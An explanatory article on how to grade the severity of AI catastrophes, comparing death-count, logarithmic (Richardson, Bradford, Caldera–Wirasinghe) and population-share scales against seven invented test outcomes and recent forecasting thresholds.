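# Scales and metrics for grading the severity of AI catastrophes

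## What it means to grade a catastrophe

A severity scale is a rule for putting disasters in order, from less bad to worse. Some scales use a count, such as the number of people killed. Others use money, or named levels such as "moderate" and "catastrophic". Earthquakes and hurricanes have long had scales of their own, but those scales do not help anyone compare an earthquake with an epidemic. The problem is especially awkward for artificial intelligence, because the outcomes that researchers discuss as AI catastrophes run from an expensive cyberattack to human extinction, and include some in which nobody dies. Severity here means how bad an outcome is if it happens, and a metric is any rule that gives each outcome a number or a level. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "severity" more narrowly, for how badly each affected person fares.)

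### Why anyone wants a single scale

In 2004 a tsunami killed more than 35,000 people in Sri Lanka and did $1.32 billion of damage. In 2013 a flood in southern Alberta, Canada, killed four people and did $5.7 billion of damage. *A universal severity classification for natural disasters* (Caldera and Wirasinghe, 2021) compares the two to show that which disaster ranks as worse depends on whether severity is measured in deaths or dollars. Ordinary words are also too imprecise to grade severity. Writers have applied "catastrophe" both to Hurricane Mitch, which killed 11,000 people in 1998, and to the 2004 tsunami as a whole, which killed about 230,000. Caldera and Wirasinghe propose a scale from 0 to 10 for every kind of natural disaster, so that relief agencies and governments can quickly tell how much help an event calls for.

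Governments face the same problem before the event, when they decide what to prepare for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) covers 95 risks, from floods to terrorist attacks, and explains that standardised scales let planners compare them. Each acute risk, meaning a sudden event, has an impact score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). AI itself has no score because the government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuous challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. The five-point scale covers AI only through the sudden events it makes worse, such as cyberattacks.

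Lawmakers also use severity to set the point at which a legal duty begins. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by size: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator applying this clause has to decide only whether an event exceeds either threshold, not whether 60 deaths are worse than $3 billion in damage.

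Forecasters also need a threshold for what counts as an AI catastrophe, because their estimates depend heavily on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

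In public debate, researchers and executives often quote a figure called p(doom), their guess at the probability that AI causes the worst kind of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome". These estimates can't be compared until both men say which outcomes they count.

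### Severity, probability and hazard magnitude

The UK register rates severity and probability separately. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nationwide power cut both have the top impact score, although the government puts the pandemic's likelihood at 5–25% over five years and calls the power cut unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls for the same separation for the worst AI outcomes. An outcome is what eventually happens, and a probability expresses uncertainty about what will happen, so a low estimated chance of survival is not itself extinction.

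Probability and severity are easy to confuse. California's definition explicitly combines them by requiring a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a certain size. The adjectives concern probability, and the 50-person threshold concerns severity. Risk analysts also multiply the two. A 1% chance of a million deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths, the same as a certain loss of 10,000 people. The product may be the right measure for setting a budget, but it doesn't show how bad the disaster would be.

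Severity also differs from hazard magnitude, the physical strength of an event. *The size of earthquakes* (Kanamori, 1980) says that Charles Richter introduced his scale in 1935 to express an earthquake's overall physical size as a single number. Damage also depends on where and when the ground shakes. Kanamori warns that the death toll in 1976, the worst year of the twentieth century for earthquake casualties, does not accurately measure the size of that year's earthquakes.

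Caldera and Wirasinghe report that, across past earthquakes, Richter magnitude has a correlation of 0.13 with deaths and 0.488 with the cost of damage, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relation with magnitude accounts for under 2% of the variation in deaths and about 24% of the variation in damage. Correlations are also weak for the standard volcanic eruption scale (0.33 with deaths and 0.09 with damage) and the tornado scale (0.339 and 0.32). Because Richter magnitude is logarithmic and this type of coefficient understates curved relations, the true link with deaths may be somewhat stronger than 0.13 suggests, but other causes would still account for most of the variation in deaths.

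The standard names for those causes are hazard, exposure (the people and property in the hazard's way) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easy to harm). Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) distinguish the three in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations disaster office. A hailstorm over a city can do more damage than a strong tornado over an empty forest because more people and property are exposed to it.

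The closest AI equivalent of hazard magnitude is a system's capability, which is a poor proxy for severity for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and have little influence outside the setting where it is used. Its possible effects on the world depend on its access, its permissions and the safeguards around it. Researchers also have no single agreed measure of capability comparable to Richter magnitude.

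### What the numbers on a scale allow

The type of scale determines whether we can average its numbers, add them or say that one disaster is ten times worse than another. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the classic account, classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry.

On an **ordinal scale**, only the order of the numbers means anything. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the values 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 5, 90 because the harder mineral would still have the higher number.

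On an **interval scale**, differences are meaningful too. The difference between 10°C and 20°C equals the difference between 20°C and 30°C. But zero is set by convention, so ratios are not meaningful. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

On a **ratio scale**, zero means none of what is being measured, and ratios are also meaningful. Counts are the simplest example, since 200 deaths are twice as many as 100.

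Averaging requires at least an interval scale. Suppose two experts place risk X at levels 1 and 5 of a five-level scale, and risk Y at levels 3 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so Y looks worse. If the top level is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but the averages become 5.5 and 3.5, so X looks worse even though neither risk has changed. Adding up the harm of several disasters requires a true zero as well as equal units, so that a year without disasters adds nothing to the total.

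Averages of ordinal levels are nevertheless common. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website that ranks AI risks by expert judgement, can display a weighted mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a mean treats the steps between levels as equal, which is hard to defend on scales of this sort. The top level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, ranges from just above one million deaths to an existential threat to humanity, so deaths alone can vary several thousandfold within that level.

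Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rule ever since. In *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, Hand (1996) reports the main reply, which is that statistical procedures rest on assumptions about how numbers are distributed, and anyone can run them on numbers of any origin. Stevens himself conceded that the averages his rule forbids often lead to fruitful results. Hand suggests that the dispute mixes two aims, representing how things are in the world and predicting what will happen. An average level may well help to predict, for example, which risks a committee will fund. But a ranking of outcomes by badness is a claim about the outcomes themselves, and the rule applies to it in full, because a ranking that reverses when somebody renames a level gives no information about those outcomes.

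Death tolls avoid this difficulty because they are counts. We can also take their logarithms, which Stevens allowed only for ratio scales. However, the logarithms cannot be added the way deaths can. If a disaster with a million deaths scores 6, for the six zeros, two such disasters together score about 6.3, not 12. A death toll is also a ratio scale only of deaths. Treating it as a ratio scale of severity requires the moral judgement that twice as many deaths are twice as bad, which counting cannot establish.

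### Names for the worst outcomes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, divides AI risks into individual and local, catastrophic, and existential risks. The terms "catastrophic" and "existential" recur throughout the literature, but their definitions differ in important ways.

A **global catastrophe** is a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible. Stauffer and colleagues set the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, a figure they admit is arbitrary. Some researchers prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Grey and Segerie also use about 10%, but of people *affected*, which is a far lower threshold than 10% killed. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed 6–20 million people, and they call a global catastrophe at least 100 times larger. Ten percent of the world's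 8.2 billion people is 820 million, which is 137 times the low estimate of Covid-19 deaths and 41 times the high one.

**Extinction** means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this strictly, so humanity is not yet extinct if a few scattered survivors remain who can no longer sustain a population, though extinction may follow.

An **existential catastrophe** is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The wording goes back to Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. It includes a collapse from which the survivors can never rebuild. Permanence is hard to verify because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will.

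**Permanent disempowerment** means that humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose their influence over the course of civilisation. Delegating decisions to machines does not count as long as people can realistically take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki classify permanent disempowerment as existential. Stauffer and colleagues define existential risk as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society, which excludes disempowerment if society continues to prosper.

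### Seven test cases

The following seven outcomes are inventions, chosen to put metrics under strain. They take the world's population as 8.2 billion.

| Case | Outcome | Deaths | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cyberattack causes $200 billion in losses | 300 | Under 0.00001% |
| B | An epidemic | 20 million | 0.24% |
| C | A war | 820 million | 10% |
| D | A disaster after which the 82 million survivors rebuild | 8.118 billion | 99% |
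| E | Extinction | 8.2 billion | 100% |
| F | People are rich, but human influence is lost for good | None | 0% |
| G | Humans survive in lasting misery that they would rather not live through | None | 0% |

These definitions handle some cases awkwardly. Case C meets Stauffer and colleagues' threshold of "at least" 10% but just misses that of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked about "more than" 10%. Case D kills almost everyone but is not existential, because the survivors rebuild, whereas case F is existential although it kills nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude from such contrasts that mortality alone cannot measure existential severity.

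They go further and doubt that such outcomes can be ranked on a single line. They describe a future by three things: biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency. They warn that these need not share a scale. Such a description can rank two outcomes only when one is at least as bad as the other in every respect. It places E below A, but it cannot rank D, where billions die and the survivors govern themselves, against F, where everyone lives and nobody governs, until somebody decides how much agency is worth how many lives.

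Every metric that yields a single ranking involves that decision, whether or not it is stated. A count of deaths gives A, B, C, D and E five different values, with D and E only 1% apart, and places F and G at zero, below the cyberattack. The size test in California's law puts A to E on the same side of its threshold. Evaluating a metric therefore means finding out which of the seven cases it separates, which it groups together, and whether the differences it shows come from the outcomes or from the method of measurement.

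## Logarithmic scales of deaths, from Richardson onward

The death tolls in test cases A to E run from 300 to 8.2 billion, too wide a range for an ordinary chart. If one millimetre stood for 300 deaths, the bar for extinction would be 27 kilometres long. A logarithmic scale fits this range because each step up means ten times as many deaths. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and meteorologist, graded wars this way, and disaster researchers have since built several other logarithmic scales.

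### Richardson's catalogue of deadly quarrels

Richardson began collecting data on wars in about 1940 to test theories about their causes. He compiled a list of wars from histories and took figures for murders from national crime reports. His book *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* appeared in 1960, seven years after his death. As Gleditsch (2020) explains in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, it covers any quarrel that caused human deaths, including murders, banditry, mutinies and insurrections as well as wars. Richardson left out accidents and natural disasters. He also left out wartime deaths from famine and disease, because he thought their causes were too hard to disentangle.

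He gave each quarrel a magnitude, a term he borrowed from astronomy, where it grades the brightness of stars:

magnitude = log₁₀(number of deaths)

A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, because 10⁰ = 1. A terror campaign that kills 100 people has magnitude 2, and a war that kills a million has magnitude 6. This scale measures harm rather than physical strength, so it is not a hazard magnitude like Richter's.

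Richardson used logarithms mainly because the data were poor. Gleditsch quotes his example of three figures for how many Union soldiers died in the American Civil War: 166,623, 279,376 and 359,528. The highest is more than twice the lowest, but their logarithms are 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6, which in Richardson's view shows how much the sources agree. Doubling any death toll adds about 0.3 to the magnitude. According to *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, a 2002 American Scientist article that shares its title with Richardson's book, it is usually possible to estimate a war's magnitude to within 0.5 either way even when nobody knows the exact toll. Richardson's bins have that width, so magnitude 6 covers everything from 316,228 to 3,162,278 deaths.

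The other attraction was that one scale could cover all human violence. Richardson knew that putting murder and war together would provoke people who saw murder as a crime and war as a patriotic duty. He replied that one large group often condemns as murder what another praises as legitimate war. Because his scale counts only deaths, it can be used without settling such disputes.

The catalogue runs from about 1820 to 1950 and includes 315 wars of magnitude 2.5 or more, meaning at least about 300 deaths. Only the two world wars reached magnitude 7. Together they killed about 36 million people, or about 60% of all deaths from deadly quarrels in the period. Quarrels of magnitude 0, with one to three deaths each, were the next largest group, killing 9.7 million people, or about 16%. Everything in between, including seven wars of magnitude 6 such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, accounts for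 less than a quarter of the deaths. The figures for riots, raids and small uprisings are the weakest part of the catalogue. Historians missed these events because they were small, and criminologists left them out because they were political, so Richardson tried to estimate the missing figures by interpolation.

Later researchers, including Clauset (2020) in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars*, have tested Richardson's ideas about how often wars of each size occur. But deciding what counts as one war is a more important problem for grading severity.

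### Where one event ends and the next begins

Wars merge, split and fade out, a problem Richardson summed up as "thinginess fails", so the number of wars in a catalogue depends on how its compiler divides them. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* (released as a dataset in 1984) lists 779 pairs of opponents where the article in American Scientist counts 315 wars.

A logarithmic scale reduces the effect of how historians divide wars. If a historian splits a war with a million deaths into two equal wars, each has magnitude 5.7 instead of 6, and both still round to 6. But the division sometimes matters. A historian who treats the two world wars as one conflict with a truce in the middle gets 36 million deaths and a magnitude of 7.56, which rounds to 8, a level that no war in the catalogue reaches.

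Disaster databases have the same problem. Caldera and Wirasinghe took their data from EM-DAT, an international database that records disasters by country, so the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami appears there as 12 separate events. The problem could be worse when AI causes harm through many small incidents. A thousand accidents with ten deaths each are a thousand events of magnitude 1 if counted separately, or one event of magnitude 4 if counted as a single catastrophe.

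An event's magnitude also depends on which deaths count as part of it. Caldera and Wirasinghe compare two sources on the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. One gives 11,000 deaths from the eruption itself (magnitude 4.04) and the other 10,000 (4.00). With the famine and disease that followed, the first source's total rises to 60,000 (4.78) and the second's to 117,000 (5.07). Including these indirect deaths raises the magnitude by 0.74 for the first source and 1.07 for the second, while their counts of direct deaths differ by only 0.04. Richardson's rule of leaving out famine and disease would be a serious restriction for AI catastrophes, since a failure of power or food supplies would kill mainly indirectly.

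### From wars to disasters

Keller and Wilson, in *An Evaluation of Chemically Related Disasters Using the Bradford Disaster Scale*, applied Richardson's formula to disasters of every kind. They worked at the University of Bradford in England, and they thought that emotion made disasters hard to compare and that people struggle to grasp tolls ranging from ten to a million. Their definition of a disaster requires at least ten deaths from one event over a relatively short period. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, which killed 28 people, has magnitude 1.45, and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 166, has 2.22. (They print 3.00 for the gas leak at Bhopal in India, but the logarithm of their figure of 2,000 deaths is 3.30.)

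The Bradford scale also sorts disasters into classes, but it rounds the logarithm of the death toll down, whereas Richardson rounded it to the nearest whole number. Class 2 therefore runs from 100 to 1,000 deaths, and an event with 500 deaths is Bradford class 2 but Richardson magnitude 3.

For Europe between 1888 and 1988, Keller and Wilson count 901 disasters in class 1, 217 in class 2, 19 in class 3, four in class 4 and one in class 5. The class 5 disaster killed at least 100,000 people, more than all 901 class 1 disasters combined, since each of those killed fewer than 100. Keller and Wilson nevertheless suggest that emergency planners concentrate on man-made disasters with 20 to 50 deaths, because those are the ones they can expect to face.

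Researchers soon used the Bradford scale for more than ranking disasters. In *Proposed Disaster Scale and Associated Model for Calculating Return Periods*, Keller, Wilson and Al-Madhari (1992) combined it with estimates of how often a disaster of each magnitude recurs. In *Analysis of fatality, injury, evacuation and cost data*, Keller, Meniconi and colleagues (1997) also converted injuries, evacuations and costs to magnitudes. In *Equivalent Hazard Magnitude Scale*, Wang and Sebastian classify the Bradford scale as an impact scale and warn against using such scales to compare the physical strength of different hazards.

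A rougher scale by the engineer Mohamed Gad-el-Hak has five levels, again in tenfold steps. Caldera, Wirasinghe and Zanzotto (2016) describe it in *An Approach to Classification of Natural Disasters by Severity* and call its ranges arbitrary. Its top level, "gargantuan", begins at 10,000 casualties, where a casualty is anyone killed, injured, displaced or "tormented". That level therefore includes case G, in which all of humanity lives in misery but nobody dies, but it also includes a flood that displaces 10,001 people.

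### The 0-to-10 scale of Caldera and Wirasinghe

Caldera and Wirasinghe's universal scale extends the tenfold steps up to the whole world population. The table lists its fatality bands, with examples from their work and the 2016 paper.

| Level | Deaths | Name | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | White | Fort McMurray wildfire, Canada, 2016 |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | Emergency | Blue | A landslide that kills one person |
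| 2 | 10 to 99 | Disaster Type 1 | Green | Edmonton tornado, Canada, 1987 (27 deaths) |
| 3 | 100 to 999 | Disaster Type 2 | Green | Thailand flood, 2011 (815) |
| 4 | 1,000 to 9,999 | Calamity Type 1 | Yellow | Hurricane Katrina, US, 2005 (1,833) |
| 5 | 10,000 to 99,999 | Calamity Type 2 | Yellow | Tohoku earthquake and tsunami, Japan, 2011 (15,882) |
| 6 | 100,000 to 999,999 | Catastrophe Type 1 | Red | Haiti earthquake, 2010 (316,000) |
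| 7 | 1 million to under 10 million | Catastrophe Type 2 | Red | China floods, 1931 (over 2.5 million) |
| 8 | 10 million to under 100 million | Cataclysm Type 1 | Purple | Black Death, 1346–1353 (over 50 million) |
| 9 | 100 million to under 1 billion | Cataclysm Type 2 | Purple | A volcanic super-eruption that kills 10% of humanity |
| 10 | 1 billion or more | Partial or Full Extinction | Black | An asteroid more than 1 km across |

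Different shades mark Type 1 and Type 2. Each level number is one higher than the corresponding Bradford class, so a million deaths is magnitude 6 on Richardson's scale but level 7 here. Parallel bands cover dollar damage, but the finished scale uses only deaths.

Caldera and Wirasinghe started with deaths partly because death is final and therefore easy to define. Injuries vary in severity, and costs rise with inflation and with the wealth of the place affected. Another reason was that Caldera and Wirasinghe found that deaths correlate with other losses. Across tornadoes, deaths have a correlation of 0.78 with injuries and 0.83 with damage. Across volcanic eruptions, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.54.

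These correlations justify using deaths as a stand-in for other harms only in events like those that produced the data. They already fail for some natural disasters. The Fort McMurray fire killed nobody and the 2013 Alberta flood killed four, yet Caldera and Wirasinghe count both among Canada's costliest disasters. The correlations offer even less support for using deaths in case F, where people grow rich and lose control of their future, because nothing in the tornado record suggests that deaths would track such a loss.

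The names of the levels have changed more than the death ranges they label. The band from 1,000 to 9,999 deaths, which includes Hurricane Katrina, has stayed the same, but its name changed from "catastrophe" in the 2016 version to "calamity" in 2021. Caldera and Wirasinghe (2024), in *Evolution of natural disaster terminologies*, then moved "calamity" below "disaster", which makes Katrina a "disaster". They did this after asking people to rank the words. The 624 people who completed the first survey, which gave no definitions, put "emergency" lowest, followed by "calamity", "disaster", and then "catastrophe" and "cataclysm" together. In a second survey, people who saw dictionary definitions distinguished only two levels among the five words.

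The name of the top level, "Partial or full extinction", is more seriously misleading, because almost all the disasters it covers would leave survivors. The level begins at one billion deaths, about 12% of the present world population, which would leave 7.2 billion people alive. Its range is no wider than the others on the logarithmic scale, since the whole population is only 8.2 times its lower limit.

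### The seven test cases

Caldera and Wirasinghe designed their scale for natural disasters, but its arithmetic works for any event with a death toll.

| Case | Deaths | Magnitude | Level | Name of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cyberattack | 300 | 2.477 | 3 | Disaster Type 2 |
| B. Epidemic | 20 million | 7.301 | 8 | Cataclysm Type 1 |
| C. War | 820 million | 8.914 | 9 | Cataclysm Type 2 |
| D. 99% killed, survivors rebuild | 8.118 billion | 9.909 | 10 | Partial or Full Extinction |
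| E. Extinction | 8.2 billion | 9.914 | 10 | Partial or Full Extinction |
| F. Lasting loss of influence | None | Undefined | 0 | None |
| G. Lasting misery | None | Undefined | 0 | None |

Cases A, B and C are far apart, and many other disasters would fit between them. In this part of the range, catastrophes form a continuum from a single death upwards, and sorting them into levels adds jumps that aren't in the outcomes. For instance, Stauffer and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 killed 6–20 million people. That is a modest uncertainty in magnitude, from 6.8 to 7.3, but it crosses the line between a "catastrophe" and a "cataclysm".

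Cases F and G have no magnitude because they had no deaths, and zero has no logarithm. Caldera and Wirasinghe had to remove 3,287 disasters without deaths from their data before taking logarithms. They assign such events to a separate level 0. Giving F and G a magnitude of 0 on Richardson's scale would be wrong, because he defined that as the score for a murder.

### Compression at the top

Cases D and E are almost the same on a logarithmic scale, although they are the furthest apart under the idea of existential catastrophe. If a fraction *f* of humanity dies, the magnitude is −log₁₀(*f*) below that of extinction. For D, *f* is 0.99 and the difference is 0.004. The magnitudes of cyberattacks that kill 300 and 303 people differ by the same amount. Richardson recorded the Civil War estimates to one decimal place, and at that precision D and E are both 9.9.

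Killing half of humanity has a magnitude of 9.613, so every outcome between that and the death of everyone fits into the last 0.301 of the scale. Two estimates of the same war's death toll also differ by 0.301 when one is double the other.

D and E score almost the same partly because the scale counts deaths rather than survivors, since an ordinary death count also puts them only 1% apart. But an ordinary count still shows a gap of 82 million people, four times the death toll of the epidemic in case B, and on the logarithmic scale that gap almost disappears. Taking the logarithm of the number of survivors would reverse the pattern. Case D would score 7.9 and extinction would have no score, while the cyberattack and the epidemic would be nearly indistinguishable at 9.914 and 9.913.

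The magnitude that corresponds to extinction also rises as the population grows, so a magnitude alone does not show whether anyone is left. The article in American Scientist ends with the remark that after a war of magnitude 9.8 nobody would be left to say anything. That was about right for the world population in 2002, but today such a war would kill 6.3 billion people and leave 1.9 billion.

### Whether a logarithm understates large death tolls

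An increase from 10 deaths to 100 raises the magnitude by 1, and so does an increase from 10 million to 100 million, although the first adds 90 deaths and the second adds 90 million. To anyone who thinks every death matters equally, a measure of severity that treats these increases as equal seems badly wrong morally. Stefan Jovanovich, a commentator on the website Daily Speculations, similarly criticizes Richardson, calling it "just plain bad history" to give wars of very different importance the same magnitude.

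Part of Jovanovich's complaint applies only to rounded magnitudes. Wars with 400,000 and 3 million deaths both round to magnitude 6, but their unrounded magnitudes are 5.6 and 6.5. The rest of the complaint is about using deaths to measure importance, and it would apply equally to an ordinary count of deaths.

The reply to the moral objection is that a logarithmic scale measures the size of a disaster without specifying how much worse each step is. Taking a logarithm loses no information, since anyone can convert 7.301 back to about 20 million deaths. Someone who values all lives equally can compare the converted tolls, and someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the number of deaths alone would make it can add a further penalty.

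Using logarithmic magnitudes only to label and rank disasters doesn't put a value on deaths, but averaging the magnitudes does. Suppose one policy has an even chance of causing one death or a billion, and another is certain to cause 100,000. The first policy's magnitudes are 0 and 9, which average 4.5, and the second policy's magnitude is 5. By average magnitude the second policy is worse, although the first has 5,000 times as many expected deaths. Averaging gives each death much less weight as the toll rises. Risk assessors who average experts' scores on a logarithmic scale make the same moral choice, whether or not they intend to.

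Convenience is a better defence of the tenfold steps than the rarity of more severe disasters, which Caldera and colleagues also cite in their 2016 paper. Tenfold steps are easy to remember and cover the whole range in a few levels, whereas a disaster's rarity doesn't affect how bad it is. Rarity is also hard to estimate at the top of the scale. The data that Caldera and Wirasinghe used for the later version contain no disaster with more than 300,000 deaths, so the figures for levels 7 to 10 are extrapolations. One of their fitted curves implies that 2 in 10,000 severe natural disasters would kill at least a billion people, while the curve they prefer implies 3 in 100 million, a rate more than 6,000 times lower.

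Caldera (2024), in *Innovative Universal Severity Classification System for Natural Disasters*, proposes a successor scale that combines deaths, injuries, homelessness, the number of people affected and economic damage in a "dis-utility function", a formula for how bad people judge an outcome to be. Caldera fitted the function to more than 6,000 survey responses. The levels still run from 0 to 10, with partial or full extinction at the top. Because the formula weighs different harms against one another, the scale's defenders cannot answer the moral objection by saying that it only measures size. The scale might give a high score to a disaster without deaths, but it would register case F only if "affected" included people who are comfortable but have lost all say over their future.

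## Fraction of the population killed

The fraction of the population killed is the death toll divided by the number of people alive when the disaster began. Unlike the toll alone, it shows how much of humanity is lost. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 always means extinction.

Dividing deaths by population makes little difference to how disasters compare if they strike the same population. All seven test cases assume 8.2 billion people, so cases A to E keep the order and proportions they had as death tolls. It matters when we compare disasters from different centuries, or when we divide by a local population instead of the world's. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed 316,000 people by Caldera and Wirasinghe's figure, or about 3% of Haitians and 0.005% of humanity.

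### How the ranking changes

| Disaster | Deaths | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 50–200 million | About 440 million | 11–45% |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | About 2.3 billion | 3.0–3.7% |
| Tambora eruption, 1815, with famine and disease | 60,000–117,000 | About 1 billion | 0.006–0.012% |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 316,000 | About 6.9 billion | 0.005% |

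The death tolls for Tambora and Haiti and the low figure for the Black Death come from Caldera and Wirasinghe. The other figures are commonly cited estimates, and the estimate of world population in the 1340s is especially rough.

The Haiti earthquake killed at least 2.7 times as many people as Tambora, but Tambora killed a larger share of humanity on either estimate. If the Black Death killed near 50 million people, the Second World War killed more people but a much smaller share of humanity. At the high estimate of 200 million, the plague was worse on both measures. The plague ranks above the war by share unless the plague killed fewer than about 16 million people, which is far below any estimate of its toll in the table.

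### Deaths or shares

People who think every death counts equally have a good reason to reject the share of the population killed as a measure of badness. Ten million deaths would have been 2.3% of humanity in the 1340s but would be 0.12% today. A severity measure based on shares would therefore rate the same death toll as milder today only because more people are alive whom the disaster didn't affect, which makes no difference to the victims.

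The argument for using the fraction killed is that survivors have to grow food, nurse the sick and keep institutions running. On the low estimate of its death toll, the Black Death left about eight survivors for each person it killed, while the Second World War left at least 26. If severity means damage to a society's ability to function, the plague was worse even if it killed fewer people.

But the share killed is only a rough guide to recovery, because the number of survivors matters too. Killing 99% of humanity today would leave 82 million people, while killing 99% of an island's 10,000 inhabitants would leave 100. Where the deaths occur also matters. Europe's 745 million or so people make up about 9% of humanity, so a disaster that killed every European and nobody else would not reach a 10% threshold. A disaster that killed one person in ten in every country would reach it, though most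 countries would probably still have working governments.

We can't tell from history what share of a population would have to die for recovery to fail. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, but most of the continent's kingdoms, towns and universities survived.

### Where researchers set the cut-off

*Extinction of the human species*, a review article, notes that global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković made an early attempt at one using absolute numbers. A disaster with 10,000 deaths would not qualify and one with 10 million would, and they gave parallel figures in dollars. They left the range between these figures vague. Ten percent of today's population is 82 times 10 million, so the epidemic in case B is a global catastrophe under their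 definition but falls far short under later ones.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, defines two classes by the percentage of the world's population lost. "Global decimation" is a loss of 10% or more, and "global catastrophe" is a loss of 25%. Both also require severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, and the losses can take years or decades.

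Cremades (2026), a co-author of a horizon scan (a survey of experts about emerging dangers), gives a looser definition in a summary. Cremades describes a global catastrophic risk as roughly something that could kill a quarter of humanity *or* severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or governance. With "or" in place of "and", an event that destroyed governments but killed few people would qualify. Five of the scan's top 15 issues centre on AI, and the highest-ranked is the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems.

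The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held from June to October 2022, used two levels of severity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, which is strictly near-extinction. At today's population, that threshold corresponds to killing 99.99994% of humanity.

### What justifies 10%

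Kemp and colleagues call their thresholds partly arbitrary, but explain that 10% marks a loss with a precedent and 25% a loss without one. The low estimate for the Black Death, 11%, fits this well, but the higher estimates don't. A quarter of the population in the 1340s was about 110 million people, so if the plague killed 200 million, a 25% loss has happened before. Whether a loss has a precedent also depends on how unusual it is rather than how bad it is. Kemp and colleagues describe the percentages as general heuristics, and say that illness and cultural and economic loss also need considering.

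A better defence of 10% is that it is practical for forecasting. It excludes every disaster since 1900, including the Second World War, so forecasters don't have to argue about whether recent events count. It is also low enough that survivors could check whether the event had happened. Using the same figure in every survey should make the results comparable.

Still, outcomes don't change abruptly at the 10% threshold. Disasters that kill 9.9% and 10.1% of humanity differ by 16 million deaths, less than the toll of the epidemic in case B, but only the larger one counts as a catastrophe.

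### Three versions of the same threshold

Surveys that use "10%" may not all measure the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The institute also runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives the definition for Metaculus's series on global catastrophes.

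| Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| AIRO | An event "kills at least 10% of the global population" |
| LEAP | Within five years, deaths exceed 10% of the population that was living when the period began |
| Metaculus | The human population falls by at least 10% in five years or less |

The differences are larger than they look because ordinary births and deaths also affect the totals. About 62 million people now die each year, or roughly 300 million in five years. Read literally, LEAP's wording includes those deaths, so a disaster that killed about 500 million more people would meet the threshold. AIRO's wording requires the event itself to kill 820 million. The Metaculus threshold also requires about 820 million deaths if they happen suddenly. If they are spread over five years and births continue at the normal rate of about 130 million a year, the disaster has to kill nearly 1.2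 billion people to reduce the population by a tenth.

The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. Suppose famine and disease kill an extra 1.5% of people each year for 20 years. They would kill 26% of the population in total but only 7% in any five-year period. Such a disaster would miss the Metaculus threshold but could meet Kemp and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe. This matters for AI because some routes to disaster that researchers discuss, such as a gradual failure of institutions, would take decades.

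### Current forecasts

AIRO and LEAP both include questions about catastrophes caused by AI and about catastrophes from any cause. The AIRO figures are from September 10, 2026, and the LEAP figures are median expert answers from May and June 2026.

| Probability of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
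| Any cause: AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: LEAP | Not reported | 4.2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the unweighted median of probabilities from four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

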